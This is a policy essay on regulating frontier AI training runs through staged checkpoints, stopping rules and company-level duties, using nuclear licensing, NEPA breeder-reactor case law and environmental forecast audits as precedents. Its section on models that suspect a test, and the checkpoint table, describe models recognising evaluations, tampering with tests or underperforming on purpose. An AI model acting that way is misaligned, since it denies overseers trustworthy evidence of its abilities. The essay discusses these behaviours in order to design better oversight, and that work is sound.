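The government approved the Ekati diamond mine, north-east of Yellowknife, in 1996 on condition that an independent agency monitor its environmental performance. The agency helped the company improve its own monitoring and identified problems such as changes in oxygen levels under the winter ice. Some of the evidence in the agency's favour comes from its own reports, though an outside evaluation also praised its technical work.

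Recent Canadian approvals have more demanding written conditions. In *How are follow-up programs implemented in Canada?*, MacKay, James and colleagues (2024) ran a keyword search on the conditions attached to 45 projects in British Columbia and Nunavut. Every project had conditions on monitoring, and 87 percent mentioned adaptive management, which means changing course in response to results. The search could not show whether anyone met these conditions. MacKay and colleagues, who work for an environmental consultancy, also found that companies do not always have to publish their monitoring results. Ecojustice had criticized the same gap under an earlier act in *Environmental assessment law reform*.

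MacKay and colleagues recommend trigger-action response plans, which set out in advance what the company will do if a measurement passes a given level. A mine might agree to slow its trucks if caribou numbers near the road fall by a tenth, and to close the road if they fall by a quarter. Hibernia's expandable camp worked on the same principle, and stopping rules for a training run could too.

### Licensing a reactor in two steps

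Nuclear regulators have long had a way to approve something that nobody has built yet. Under the traditional American procedure, a company first submits a preliminary safety analysis describing the site, the main features of the design and the research needed to settle open questions. If the regulator is reasonably confident that the company can settle those questions in time, it grants a construction permit. The company later submits a final analysis of the actual plant and applies for a separate licence to operate it.

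The procedure reached the Supreme Court because of a breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers told it that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The Commission allowed construction anyway and described the permit as "a step toward a license rather than the equivalent thereof". Labour unions challenged the permit, and in 1960 the D.C. Circuit set it aside, saying that if it stood, it was "plainly probable, in a high degree" that the company would get its operating licence.

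In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two. The majority found that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, with a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice Douglas, dissenting, replied that the act set no separate safety test for the second step, so a finished plant would get its licence unless somebody showed good cause to refuse. He also warned that no agency would want to be responsible for a "white elephant" after a company had spent millions. The reactor received its licence. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the core melted, though nobody was hurt.

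Regulators occasionally refused at the second step. In January 1984 a licensing board turned down the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois over doubts about quality control, but approved it later that year after further inspections. In 1989 the government added a combined licence for construction and operation as another route. The applicant must state before construction which inspections and tests the finished plant will have to pass, so neither side can easily change the standard after the applicant has spent the money. This works best for a standard design whose behaviour engineers understand, and a new frontier model doesn't fit that description. But a developer could agree to the tests and pass marks in advance, even if it could not predict the results.

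### A staged scheme for one training run

The table combines these ideas into a possible scheme for a single frontier model. The last column shows how much of the scheme was already law in December 2026. The EU entries marked "code" bind only companies that sign the voluntary code of practice.

| Stage | What the developer does | What stops the work | Who checks | What existing laws require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
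| Before the main run | Files forecasts for a fixed set of tests, a list of open questions and its stopping rules; opens its security to inspection | Failed inspection, or rules too vague to apply | Regulator | General safety framework (California; New York and Illinois from 2027; EU code); notice of computation (EU) |
| After 10, 25 and 50 percent of the main run | Tests an interim copy | Result above the forecast range, a listed dangerous ability, or a security breach | Independent evaluator, who reports to the regulator | Lighter tests at set points (EU code) |
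| During later training | Repeats the tests after each large gain | The same results, or signs that the model has tampered with a test | Independent evaluator | Lighter tests at set points (EU code) |
| Before internal use | Runs the full tests in an isolated environment, with safeguards off | Failure of a test agreed before the run | Regulator's own testers | Framework must cover internal use, with risk summaries sent to the state (California) |
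| Before release | Submits a safety case for the finished model | Regulator finds the case inadequate | Regulator and outside reviewers | Published report (California); report to the AI Office (EU code) |
| After release | Reports incidents, monitors use and retests after major changes | Serious incident or newly found ability | Auditor and regulator | Incident reports (California; New York from 2027); yearly audits (Illinois, from 2028) |

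Most of the documents in the table already exist in some form. The missing pieces are forecasts for a particular training run, an inspection before it starts and a regulator's power to halt it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer uses small trial models to forecast that the finished model will complete between 20 and 35 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The developer also files a forecast for each checkpoint, including 10 to 18 percent for the interim copy tested after a quarter of the computation. If that copy completes 30 percent, the run pauses while the developer explains the error and files a new forecast. If the new forecast is for a more capable model than the approved security was meant to protect, the developer must improve the security before resuming the run. A separate rule would apply even if the forecasts were accurate. For example, if an interim copy could break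 into a realistic company network without help, the run would stop until the regulator agreed to let it continue.

An interim copy does not reliably follow instructions, so it may fail a task it could do after a little more training. Evaluators would have to give each copy some of that training before testing it, which takes time. If a $1 billion run lasts 100 days, it costs $10 million a day, so three five-day pauses would cost $150 million if the chips stood idle, though the developer could use them for other work.

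The timing of the checkpoints also affects what a careful regulator should decide. The earlier example had a run costing $1 billion, a model with benefits worth $1.5 billion and an expected harm of $0.8 billion. After the developer has spent a tenth of the money, $0.9 billion of the cost remains avoidable, so the regulator should stop the run:

1.5 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.2

After half the money has gone, the regulator should let it continue:

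1.5 − 0.5 − 0.8 = +0.2

The balance changes 30 percent of the way through the training run. The problem with nuclear power stations therefore reappears within the run, since stopping costs least at the early checkpoints, which provide the least evidence about the finished model. The problem is milder than with a reactor, because a developer that stops early can use its chips to train something else, whereas a half-built power station has almost no other use.

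The developer would probably have to draft the stopping rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Under this approach, the law would require stopping rules that an outsider could apply, the developer would propose the numbers, and the regulator would accept or reject them before the run.

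### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would object that this scheme depends on identifying a single model and a single run. They want the law to apply to large AI developers instead. In their example, it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plan to spend that much in the current one.

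Their main reason is that training computation has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released its o1 model along with a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Such models also perform better when given more time to work on an answer, which does not increase their training computation.

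Even counting the computation would be difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed experiments, restarts after a crash, and the generation of artificial training data, and how to treat models that keep learning while people use them. Any rule would give developers a way to stay just below the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much American financial law applies to the institution. Similarly, a review of one model would miss an AI developer failing to vet its staff, losing a valuable algorithm to a foreign government, or combining several harmless models into a dangerous system.

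Under their scheme, developers might have to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they were training, storing or using. They might also have to report major decisions between those dates, whatever the company called them. This duty would continue after a regulator approved a plan, so it would avoid the problem in the Utah case. California's SB 53 already applies mainly to the company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose their evidence, while letting public bodies check their claims.

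However, a rule for companies does not settle whether a particular training run should go ahead. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be, and their examples range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They also concede that rules for large companies could be inadequate if smaller ones learned to build dangerous models. The two approaches are compatible, because a law could regulate a company based on its spending and also require staged approval for its largest runs.

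They also argue that if a law imposes burdens when a model shows a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for that property. This applies directly to stopping rules, because a company that chose and ran its own checkpoint tests could avoid a pause by running weak tests. The scheme therefore needs independent evaluators at the checkpoints, but not for routine reports.

### Pressure to continue

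Stopping rules are easy to accept when nobody expects to break them. Late in an expensive run, managers may decide that a test was too sensitive or the original limit was unrealistic. They may be right, which makes it hard to tell a justified correction from an excuse. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company and its reviewers can also be unsure whether a model has crossed a line, as with Anthropic's early warning threshold.

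A regulator could require its consent for any change to the rules during a run. That would make the rules harder to weaken quietly, but officials also face pressure, especially if they believe a foreign rival is close behind. Automatic pauses would help a little, because someone would have to take responsibility for restarting the run.

### Models that suspect a test

Staged evidence is attractive because tests of a real model should reveal more than forecasts. That advantage shrinks if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its tendency to behave well, in 96 percent of cases.

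A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily changed its behaviour. But good results become harder to interpret, because a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only under observation could get the same score. Bad results remain informative. Capability tests are less affected, since a model cannot complete a difficult task it lacks the ability to do. It could still fail on purpose, so a result far below the forecast range at a checkpoint should also prompt an investigation.

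Testing earlier copies of the model may help, since a weaker model might be worse at recognising a test, but evaluators learn less from it about the final model. They can also make tests more realistic or examine how the model behaves in ordinary work. The best evidence of behaviour in ordinary work comes from internal use, which the scheme permits only after testing. A regulator might reasonably allow a small trial inside the company first, with limited access and close monitoring, and extend it as evidence accumulates.

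### Finding out too late

Tests at a checkpoint show only what the model could do at that point. Between two checkpoints, the model may gain a dangerous ability and a thief may copy the model. Employees may also use an interim copy before the formal tests, particularly if it is good at writing software. Testing more often shortens these gaps but does not eliminate them.

The developer therefore cannot postpone the precautions against theft, internal use and dangerous tests that supporters of a pre-training licence want in place before the run. How strong those precautions must be depends on what the finished model can probably do, so even a staged scheme needs some forecast at the start.

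## How early a new technology can be assessed: the breeder reactor ruling

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was developing the breeder reactor, a new kind of nuclear reactor. Critics wanted it to assess the environmental impact of the whole technology before anyone had built a commercial industry around it. The Commission refused, saying it would have to "look into the crystal ball". In 1973 a federal appeals court disagreed and set out four questions for deciding when an assessment is due.

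### The breeder programme

Most reactors depend on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder reactor surrounds its core with uranium-238, a far more common form that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Neutrons from the core turn some of it into plutonium, which engineers can extract and use as fuel. They expected a typical breeder to make enough plutonium in about ten years to refuel itself and a second reactor of similar size. But plutonium is very toxic, a thief could make a bomb from it, and the liquid sodium that cools the reactor reacts violently with water. An early breeder near Detroit partly melted in 1966.

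The Commission published a ten-volume plan in 1968 to create a competitive breeder industry as well as a working design. In June 1971 President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. Federal spending soon passed $100 million a year. In a 1969 study cited in *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs* (Golub, 1974), the Commission forecast that American utilities would order 49 commercial breeders in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the decade after that.

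The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued the Commission in May 1971, asking only for an environmental impact statement on the programme as a whole (Environmental Law Reporter, 1971). The Commission accepted that it had to write a statement for each test facility and demonstration plant, but its position on the programme kept changing. It argued first that NEPA covered only particular facilities, then that each facility's statement would include an overall assessment. However, its chairman had told Congress that covering such broad questions in a report about one facility would be a big mistake. The Commission also promised an "environmental survey" of the whole programme, without saying whether the survey would follow NEPA's procedures.

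The district judge was more troubled by the timing. The judge told the institute's lawyer that nobody needed an impact statement when physics had got no further than E = mc², but that somebody would certainly need one long before the country had a thousand breeders. It was hard to say "exactly where in this chain" the duty to prepare one began. In March 1972 the judge ruled that the programme had not reached that point.

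### Too early or too late

The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had also written the *Calvert Cliffs* opinion, reasoned that developing a technology affects the environment because nobody can build the plants until the technology exists. Once the government has paid to make a technology commercially workable, the investment creates pressure to use it.

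Wright saw that this argument could require an assessment too early. Early in research, an assessment would consist of generalities and guesswork. NEPA "requires predictions, but not prophecy". By the time the technology has proved itself, an assessment can be thorough and accurate, but the money has been spent and the other options are no longer available. An agency therefore has to write its assessment when it knows enough to make useful predictions and can still change its decision. The court offered four questions for deciding when that is.

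| Question | The court's answer for the breeder in 1973 |
|---|---|
| How likely is the technology to become commercially workable, and how soon? | Very likely, with a demonstration promised by 1980 |
| How much meaningful information exists about its effects and about the alternatives? | A good deal, including estimates of one plant's yearly waste and of the number of plants |
| How far is development making commitments that nobody can reverse, and closing off other options? | Spending of over $100 million a year was already slowing work on other reactor designs |
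| How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds? | Among the most significant of any federal programme, with 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000 |

The second answer did the most damage to the Commission's case. To persuade Congress to pay for the programme, the Commission had produced a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond the year 2000. The court wrote that the talk of crystal balls therefore had "a hollow ring". The analysis put no figure on environmental costs, but the court thought that if the Commission trusted its forecasts enough to ask for money, it could make parallel forecasts of the harm. It could estimate the total waste by multiplying the waste from one plant by the number of plants it expected.

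The court allowed the Commission to be much vaguer about reactors in the year 2000 than a highway agency would be about traffic on a new road, and to amend the impact statement as it learned more. But the Commission had to say which effects were still unknown. An agency could decide that it was too early for an impact statement, provided it gave reasons and reconsidered regularly, perhaps every year. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) suggested that agencies might find it easier to write an impact statement than to justify not writing one.

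The ruling did not stop the programme. The institute had not asked for an injunction, and the court doubted that it could ever order the Commission under NEPA to choose the course that best suited the act's policies.

The court also had to decide whether the institute could sue, since the commercial breeders that might harm its members did not exist. It accepted that the institute suffered an injury by losing information it would have passed on to the public. This ruling would help a group challenging the assessment of an untrained model, although the same court later doubted that such an injury is enough by itself to allow a suit.

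### The programme statement

The Commission issued a draft programme statement in March 1974. *Current Economic Status of the U.S. LMFBR Program* (Cochran, 1974) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency gave the draft its lowest rating, "inadequate". Thomas Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, thought the Commission had made the breeder look profitable by choosing favourable figures for electricity demand, uranium supplies, construction costs and the discount rate, which determines how much a benefit decades away is worth today.

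The Commission published a proposed final version in January 1975, just as Congress was replacing the agency with two new bodies. One of them, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), took over the programme and held hearings that May. Gus Speth, who had argued the institute's case in court, appeared with Cochran. In *Reasons for Delaying the Push to Commercialize the Fast Breeder Reactor* (Speth and Cochran, 1975), they complained that the document never properly considered a smaller, slower programme, and that it described solar power, conservation and other energy sources one at a time without combining them into a realistic alternative. They quoted the biochemist John Edsall, who compared the document to "a legal brief" for one side.

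Speth and Cochran also warned that the programme would be "essentially impossible to halt" once construction began on the first demonstration plant, beside the Clinch River in Tennessee. The court had the same worry about commitments, and there was good evidence for it. In July 1975 Senator Edmund Muskie, a leading author of American environmental law, told the Senate that he shared the public's concern about safety. But he still wanted breeder research to continue, partly to "help fulfill the promise of the billions of dollars already invested" (Muskie, 1975).

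ERDA's head concluded that the document showed a need for more research, but that serious problems of safety, theft, health and waste remained unsolved. The final statement followed in December 1975, two and a half years after the ruling.

### The end of Clinch River

President Jimmy Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River reactor in 1977 because he did not want plutonium to become an ordinary commercial fuel. Three years earlier, India had tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium it had separated with American help. Congress kept paying for the reactor, and *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, described the result as a stalemate. President Ronald Reagan revived the project in 1981.

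The Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (1982) updated the 1975 assessment and found no significant effects that the earlier version had missed. It did not include a new cost-benefit analysis, partly because the future price of coal, the amount of nuclear power and the date of the first commercial breeders were too uncertain for the result to be much use. The Commission had used assumptions about such factors to win its funding.

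A federal judge briefly halted work at Clinch River because of faults in an impact statement, but an appeals judge lifted the order. *Perils of Clinch River*, a 1982 article, reports that bulldozers began clearing the site that September. In October 1983, the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding, and the project ended. The government and its partners had spent about $1.7 billion, and the estimated total cost had risen from $699 million in 1972 to more than $4 billion.

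*The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) is an insider's account of the vote. Henry Sokolski had campaigned against the reactor at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and then as a Senate aide. He attributes the outcome to rising costs, conservatives who broke with the nuclear industry, and a government film of concrete exploding when it touched liquid sodium. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, blame fears about nuclear weapons and a growing belief that breeders would not be needed or competitive for decades. None of these writers credits the programme statement, although Cochran had spent years attacking it.

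The statement may have had some effect before then. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency a formal opportunity to criticise the Commission's economics, and ERDA had to hold hearings before it could finish the document. According to GAO's *Considerations for Commercializing the Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* (1976), ERDA's head accepted after mid-1975 that the programme was still research and that a decision on widespread use could wait until the mid-1980s. This was a real change from the Commission's position, which had treated a commercial industry as the goal from the start. But GAO had taken the same view as ERDA's head in a July 1975 report, and the Commission had published two earlier cost-benefit analyses without a court order, so critics would have had plenty of material even without the ruling. The ruling probably improved the debate about breeders more than it changed the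 outcome.

The history also weakens the court's best point. In the programme statement, the Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2008, but actual capacity was about 100. Utilities ordered none of the 1,235 breeders the Commission had expected by 2009, so multiplying one plant's waste by 1,235 would have given a precise but useless estimate of the total. The court had found the Commission to be inconsistent, which is a good reason to make an agency publish its forecast but doesn't show that the forecast is reliable.

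Speth and Cochran were wrong too, since Congress did halt the programme after construction had begun. GAO had long maintained that Clinch River was "not an irrevocable step". But Congress halted it six years after Carter first tried to, and only after the costs had multiplied.

### What later courts did with the ruling

The Supreme Court soon restricted the use of the four questions. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to assess coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of four states. The department was handling many separate mining applications there but had no plan for the region. The D.C. Circuit had applied a version of the four questions and concluded that an assessment might be due while the department was still considering a regional plan.

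The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that an agency must have its impact statement ready when it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and that judges may not require one earlier by weighing factors of their own. If several related proposals are pending at once, the agency must consider their combined effects. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in part, thought judges needed some way to step in sooner, because a remedy after the agency has made its proposal may come too late to influence it. In 1979 the Court also held that funding requests do not need impact statements, which removed one of the two legal grounds for the breeder ruling.

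Under *Kleppe*, an agency can study an idea for years without having to prepare an assessment, as long as it proposes nothing. If a law on AI applied to a "proposal" to train a model, a developer could exploit the same gap, because its plans may stay provisional until the week the run begins. A licensing law could close the gap by requiring an application a fixed number of days before the run. A fixed deadline is cruder than the four questions, but everyone would know when the duty began.

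Judge Wright considered a new technology again in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Scientists at the University of California had altered a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves, and they wanted to spray it on a field of crops. The test would have been among the first deliberate releases of engineered organisms into the environment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw genetic research at institutions it funded, approved it, and the foundation, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued.

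The D.C. Circuit upheld an order stopping the experiment because NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. NIH had relied on little more than a remark that they would be few and that natural processes would limit their survival. The court wanted a serious discussion of this obvious danger, not an accurate forecast of the spread. It also lifted a broader order barring NIH from approving any other releases. Following *Kleppe*, it did not require a programme statement, but it told NIH to consider whether one was needed. Researchers sprayed the bacteria in 1987, after further reviews.

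*Heckler* suggests a less demanding standard for an untrained model than the breeder ruling does. A regulator might not know how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but it can check whether the developer has analyzed that risk in more than a single sentence.

### The four questions and a training run

The breeder court's questions are still useful for thinking about when to assess a technology, even though judges can no longer use them to force an early assessment. Suppose a developer plans to start a large training run in three months.

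It would be hard for the developer to argue that success is remote, because it has already reserved the chips, hired the staff and probably promised the model to customers. Large training runs do sometimes disappoint, and in late 2024 several leading developers were reportedly unhappy with their latest ones. But even if the model is weaker than planned, the developer will probably use or sell it within a year. By contrast, the Commission's breeders were at least a decade from commercial use when the court called them far from speculative.

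Developers also make forecasts to raise money. In a document for investors that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic said it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". A developer that had written this would struggle to convince a regulator that the model's abilities were unknowable. A developer that expects to sell a model that does the work of a skilled programmer should also expect it to be fairly good at writing malicious software.

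A regulator could therefore require developers to submit whatever they have told investors about a planned model, along with the safety evidence. Since American law punishes people who knowingly mislead investors, a developer would take some risk by giving investors and the regulator different forecasts. But people who are raising money tend to exaggerate, as the forecast of 1,235 breeders shows, and an exaggerated forecast could make a mediocre model look dangerous. Forecasts made for investors also wouldn't help the regulator assess dangers unrelated to sales.

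A training run differs most from the breeder in how much other information is available. The court's multiplication made sense because engineers knew roughly how much waste one plant would produce, and only the number of plants was in doubt. A developer can make a similar estimate for familiar kinds of misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 million people use a developer's current model and the developer catches 1,000 serious attempts a month to get help with hacking. If it tells investors that the next model will have 600 million users, it should prepare for about 3,000 attempts a month. But this estimate doesn't show how many attempts would succeed, which depends on what the new model can do. For a more capable model, both the number of uses and the harm from each use are uncertain. The case for waiting depends largely on how well developers can predict capability, which is a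 separate question.

A developer has already made some commitments by the time it plans a training run. It may have spent billions on data centres, but most of that money doesn't tie it to a particular model, because it can use the same chips to train a different one. The breeder programme's earlier commitments restricted its alternatives more. Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed a rival breeder that used molten salt, but according to Cochran and colleagues, the people who would have had to approve the money were already heavily committed to the sodium design. An AI company may neglect other lines of research in the same way, but it makes that choice when it sets its research budget, well before any particular run. The irreversible step in the run itself is creating weights that somebody might steal.

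The possible harm from a frontier model is severe, and a few of the feared outcomes would be worse than anything the Commission had to consider. They are also more disputed, because experts disagree about whether the next model could help someone cause mass casualties, while nobody doubted that breeders would produce radioactive waste if utilities built them. The court treated severity as a reason to assess sooner and uncertainty as something to disclose, so it would probably have wanted an assessment before the training run.

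On this reading, three of the answers favour assessing the model before training, and the answer about information is mixed. But the court never said how to weigh the questions. The answers would also be much the same for every large run by every leading developer, so they would not help a regulator decide which runs to examine most closely.

### Public money and private money

The breeder programme belonged to the government, and the Commission published its plans, testified about them and asked for new money every year. The court could therefore find most of the evidence against the Commission in the Commission's own reports. Members of Congress could read the programme statement before their next vote, and they eventually stopped the programme by refusing to fund it. A private developer's plans are secret, and no legislature votes on its budget. An assessment of a training run would need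 both a reader with access to the plans and a legal power to stop the run, in place of the vote on funding.

In the bacteria case, NIH's rules bound only institutions that took its money, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Congress could not rely on the same arrangement for AI, because most frontier developers do not depend on federal research grants.

Frontier AI development also moves faster than the breeder programme did. The Commission and its successor took 30 months to finish the programme statement, and the Department of Energy updated it more than six years later. A main training run may last four months. Even if a developer began its assessment a year before the run, much of what it wrote about rival models and available safeguards would be out of date by the time the run ended.

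A broad statement that covers several models might work better. The Council on Environmental Quality recommended such programme statements in 1972, partly because they save agencies from reopening the same basic questions for every project. The Environmental Law Reporter described this as a tiered approach, with a general assessment first and a narrower one for each later step. An AI developer could assess its research programme once a year, covering security, the kinds of ability it is trying to create and the conditions under which it would stop. Its application for each training run could then be short and mainly explain what was new. This would resemble regulating the company, except that the developer would still need permission for each run.

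### What counts as one action

A law has to define where a training run begins and ends before anyone can assess it. Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that most existing rules are based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from pretraining, the main training run. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, Caputo thinks this assumption is failing, because developers also improve models through later training and by letting them use more computation on each answer.

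Caputo thinks that Europe's threshold, which counts the "cumulative" computation used in training, might not capture such gains unless regulators interpret the wording quite broadly. The law also refers to models, while the danger may come from a larger system in which a model uses tools and acts on its own. An assessment of the main training run alone may therefore describe a different product from the one people use.

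Environmental law has long dealt with a similar problem. An agency or company can make a large project look harmless by dividing it into small ones, which lawyers call segmentation. In an early example described by Golub, officials considering permits for an oil pipeline treated the route, the extra working space beside it and a road for hauling materials as separate matters. A federal judge ruled in 1970 that they were one application.

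Splitting can also force a decision that nobody has openly made. In San Antonio, Texas, federal officials approved the two ends of an expressway while they were still studying the middle section, which was to cross a large park. A federal appeals court stopped the work in 1971, because once the ends were finished, the road would have had almost nowhere to go except through the park. Courts have since asked whether each piece would be useful by itself and whether building one commits the agency to the next. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit used reasoning of this kind against the federal energy regulator, which had separately assessed four connected upgrades to one gas pipeline. (*Seven County* has since given agencies more freedom to decide where a project ends.)

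Under the same tests, it is fairly clear that the developer should assess the main run together with the later training it already plans, because a raw model has little commercial use and the main run makes sense only as part of a longer process. If the developer discovers a new training method a year later, it could not have described the result in its first application. Applying that method to the old model should count as a new action if the expected gain is large, even if the computation is small.

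A developer could also split training deliberately to avoid needing a licence. Suppose runs of more than 10^26 operations need one. The developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and begin a second run of the same size from the weights of the first. Neither run would need a licence, although the final model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A rule that adds up all the training behind a model would require a licence for the second run.

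The computation used to run a model fits the comparison less well, because it continues for as long as people use the model and customers may control how much they buy. Suppose a model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks with $1 of computation per task, and 45 percent with $100. An assessment based on the first figure would badly understate what a rich criminal could do. The developer could instead state the largest amount of computation and the most powerful tools that its assessment covers, test the finished model at that level, and apply again before offering more. This would work only while the developer ran the model on its own computers, because anyone with published or stolen weights could buy as much computation as they liked.

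Caputo also expects that more companies might reach the frontier if capability came to depend less on very large main training runs. A regulator could not then examine each company closely, so he suggests that it might track the main sources of progress instead. This approach might be the closest AI equivalent to the 1975 programme statement. A government body would assess a technique, such as training models to reason, and publish its findings on the risks. Each developer using the technique would then have to explain only how its own plans differed.

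## How accurate environmental forecasts proved to be

Post-project audits compare an assessment's forecasts with what happened after construction. They are a better guide to the accuracy of ordinary forecasts than one famous failure, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's wildly wrong forecast of 1,235 breeder reactors. Few people have carried out these audits. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, calls the results mixed. Assessors rarely miss an effect altogether, but they often overestimate or underestimate it.

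### An audit of 29 American statements

Paul Culhane presented one of the broadest audits of environmental forecasts at a 1985 conference in Banff, and it appeared in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). His team drew a random sample of 150 environmental impact statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 whose projects had gone ahead, covering water projects, highways, buildings, energy and public land.

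The team counted every passage about a project's future consequences as a forecast, and found 1,105. Fewer than a quarter contained numbers, and almost two-thirds were purely verbal. Only one gave a numerical probability. The rest mostly relied on words such as "will", "may" and "could". When the writers rated the importance of an effect, they called it insignificant about seven times as often as significant.

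The team then looked for evidence on 239 of the forecast effects, using existing records and 120 interviews. It found adequate numerical data for only 53 percent. It treated 44 of the others as yes-or-no questions and relied on interviews or documents for the remaining 69. Data on wildlife were especially scarce. Culhane concluded that the agencies knew too little about the effects of their own projects to improve their forecasting.

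Culhane had planned a statistical analysis, but the effects came in 53 different units of measurement, so the team judged them one by one. Some cases were easy, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' plan to blast rock from a shipping channel in the Port of Boston, close to oil storage tanks. The Corps promised that vibration at the nearest building on shore would not exceed 0.5 inches per second, and it hired a consultant to measure every blast. Only three readings in 36 days of blasting were above 0.23. One reached 0.53; for comparison, a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house produced 0.52. Culhane rounded the 0.53 down and rated the forecast "close".

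However, the Corps had justified the project by forecasting that deeper tankers would use the channel, and that forecast was wrong. The number of deep ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because their main customer, a power station, closed at about the same time.

Other forecasts were so vague that almost any outcome would have fit them. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development assessed a group of apartment buildings in St. Paul, Minnesota. It observed that school enrolment was falling and wrote that the school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students". The local school had shrunk from almost 600 pupils to about 300 in seven years, so the forecast would have held whether the new buildings brought no children or 300. Enrolment did level off in 1978, but the first residents had not yet arrived, and most of the apartments were for elderly people or wealthy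 tenants with few children. Culhane classified the result as within the range of a vague forecast.

HUD was much more definite about a housing estate in Fairfax County, Virginia, just north of a firing range used by a prison and a police academy. Its statement said "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police shot so badly that a few dozen bullets hit houses and gardens on the estate, and a federal court issued an order against the department that ran the range. HUD's forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, and Culhane rated it "inconsistent" with the outcome.

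### Three accuracy rates from one audit

Culhane sorted the 239 effects into four ranks, shown here from best to worst.

| Rank | What it contains | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Close to the forecast (65); complicated but arguably accurate (4) | 69 |
| 3 | Within the range of a vague forecast (64); no effect forecast and none visible (12); obviously true (5); not due yet (4) | 85 |
| 2 | Smaller than forecast (25); no clear effect although the agency forecast one (18); larger than forecast (10); other partly wrong cases (12) | 65 |
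| 1 | Inconsistent with the forecast (15); harmful effects that the agency missed or badly understated (5) | 20 |

The accuracy rate depends on what one does with the 85 effects in the third rank. If only the top rank counts as accurate, the rate is 29 percent:

69 ÷ 239 = 0.29

If the third rank counts as well, the rate more than doubles to 64 percent:

(69 + 85) ÷ 239 = 0.64

Someone might reasonably leave the third rank out altogether, since most of those forecasts were too vague to test. The rate is then 45 percent:

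69 ÷ (239 − 85) = 0.45

Fewer than a third of the forecasts proved accurate, but only 8 percent were clearly wrong, so both critics and defenders of impact assessment can find support in the results. Culhane called the forecasts "not inaccurate", a deliberate double negative. He put the doubtful cases in the third rank because he thought it was up to the auditors to prove a forecast wrong.

The team found only three effects that nobody had anticipated. Two were minor and beneficial, and the third was toxic sediment stirred up by a dredging project in Tacoma. Agencies had greatly understated another five effects, including one that the Environmental Protection Agency had predicted and the Corps had flatly denied.

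The agencies' forecasts of their own mitigation work had the highest average score, and the auditors noted only one promised measure that an agency had not carried out. Forecasts of controversial effects had the lowest average, and none was rated "close", perhaps because these questions were the hardest to answer or because the agency had the most to gain from a favourable answer. A licence for training a frontier model would depend mainly on controversial forecasts, so the average for all forecasts probably overstates how accurate they would be.

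### Britain and Australia

The same volume contains a smaller British audit by Brian Clark, Ronald Bisset and Paul Tomlinson. They studied two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir, and found 791 predictions. They could audit only 94 of these, or 12 percent, and reached a firm conclusion on 77, of which 44 were accurate.

Vague language ruled out only 19 predictions. Another 407 depended on conditions that had never arisen, mostly oil spills in particular weather at one of the terminals. The builders had made 184 obsolete by changing the design. For 87, nobody had collected the right data. For example, instruments near the steelworks recorded air pollution but could not separate the steelworks' share from that of other sources.

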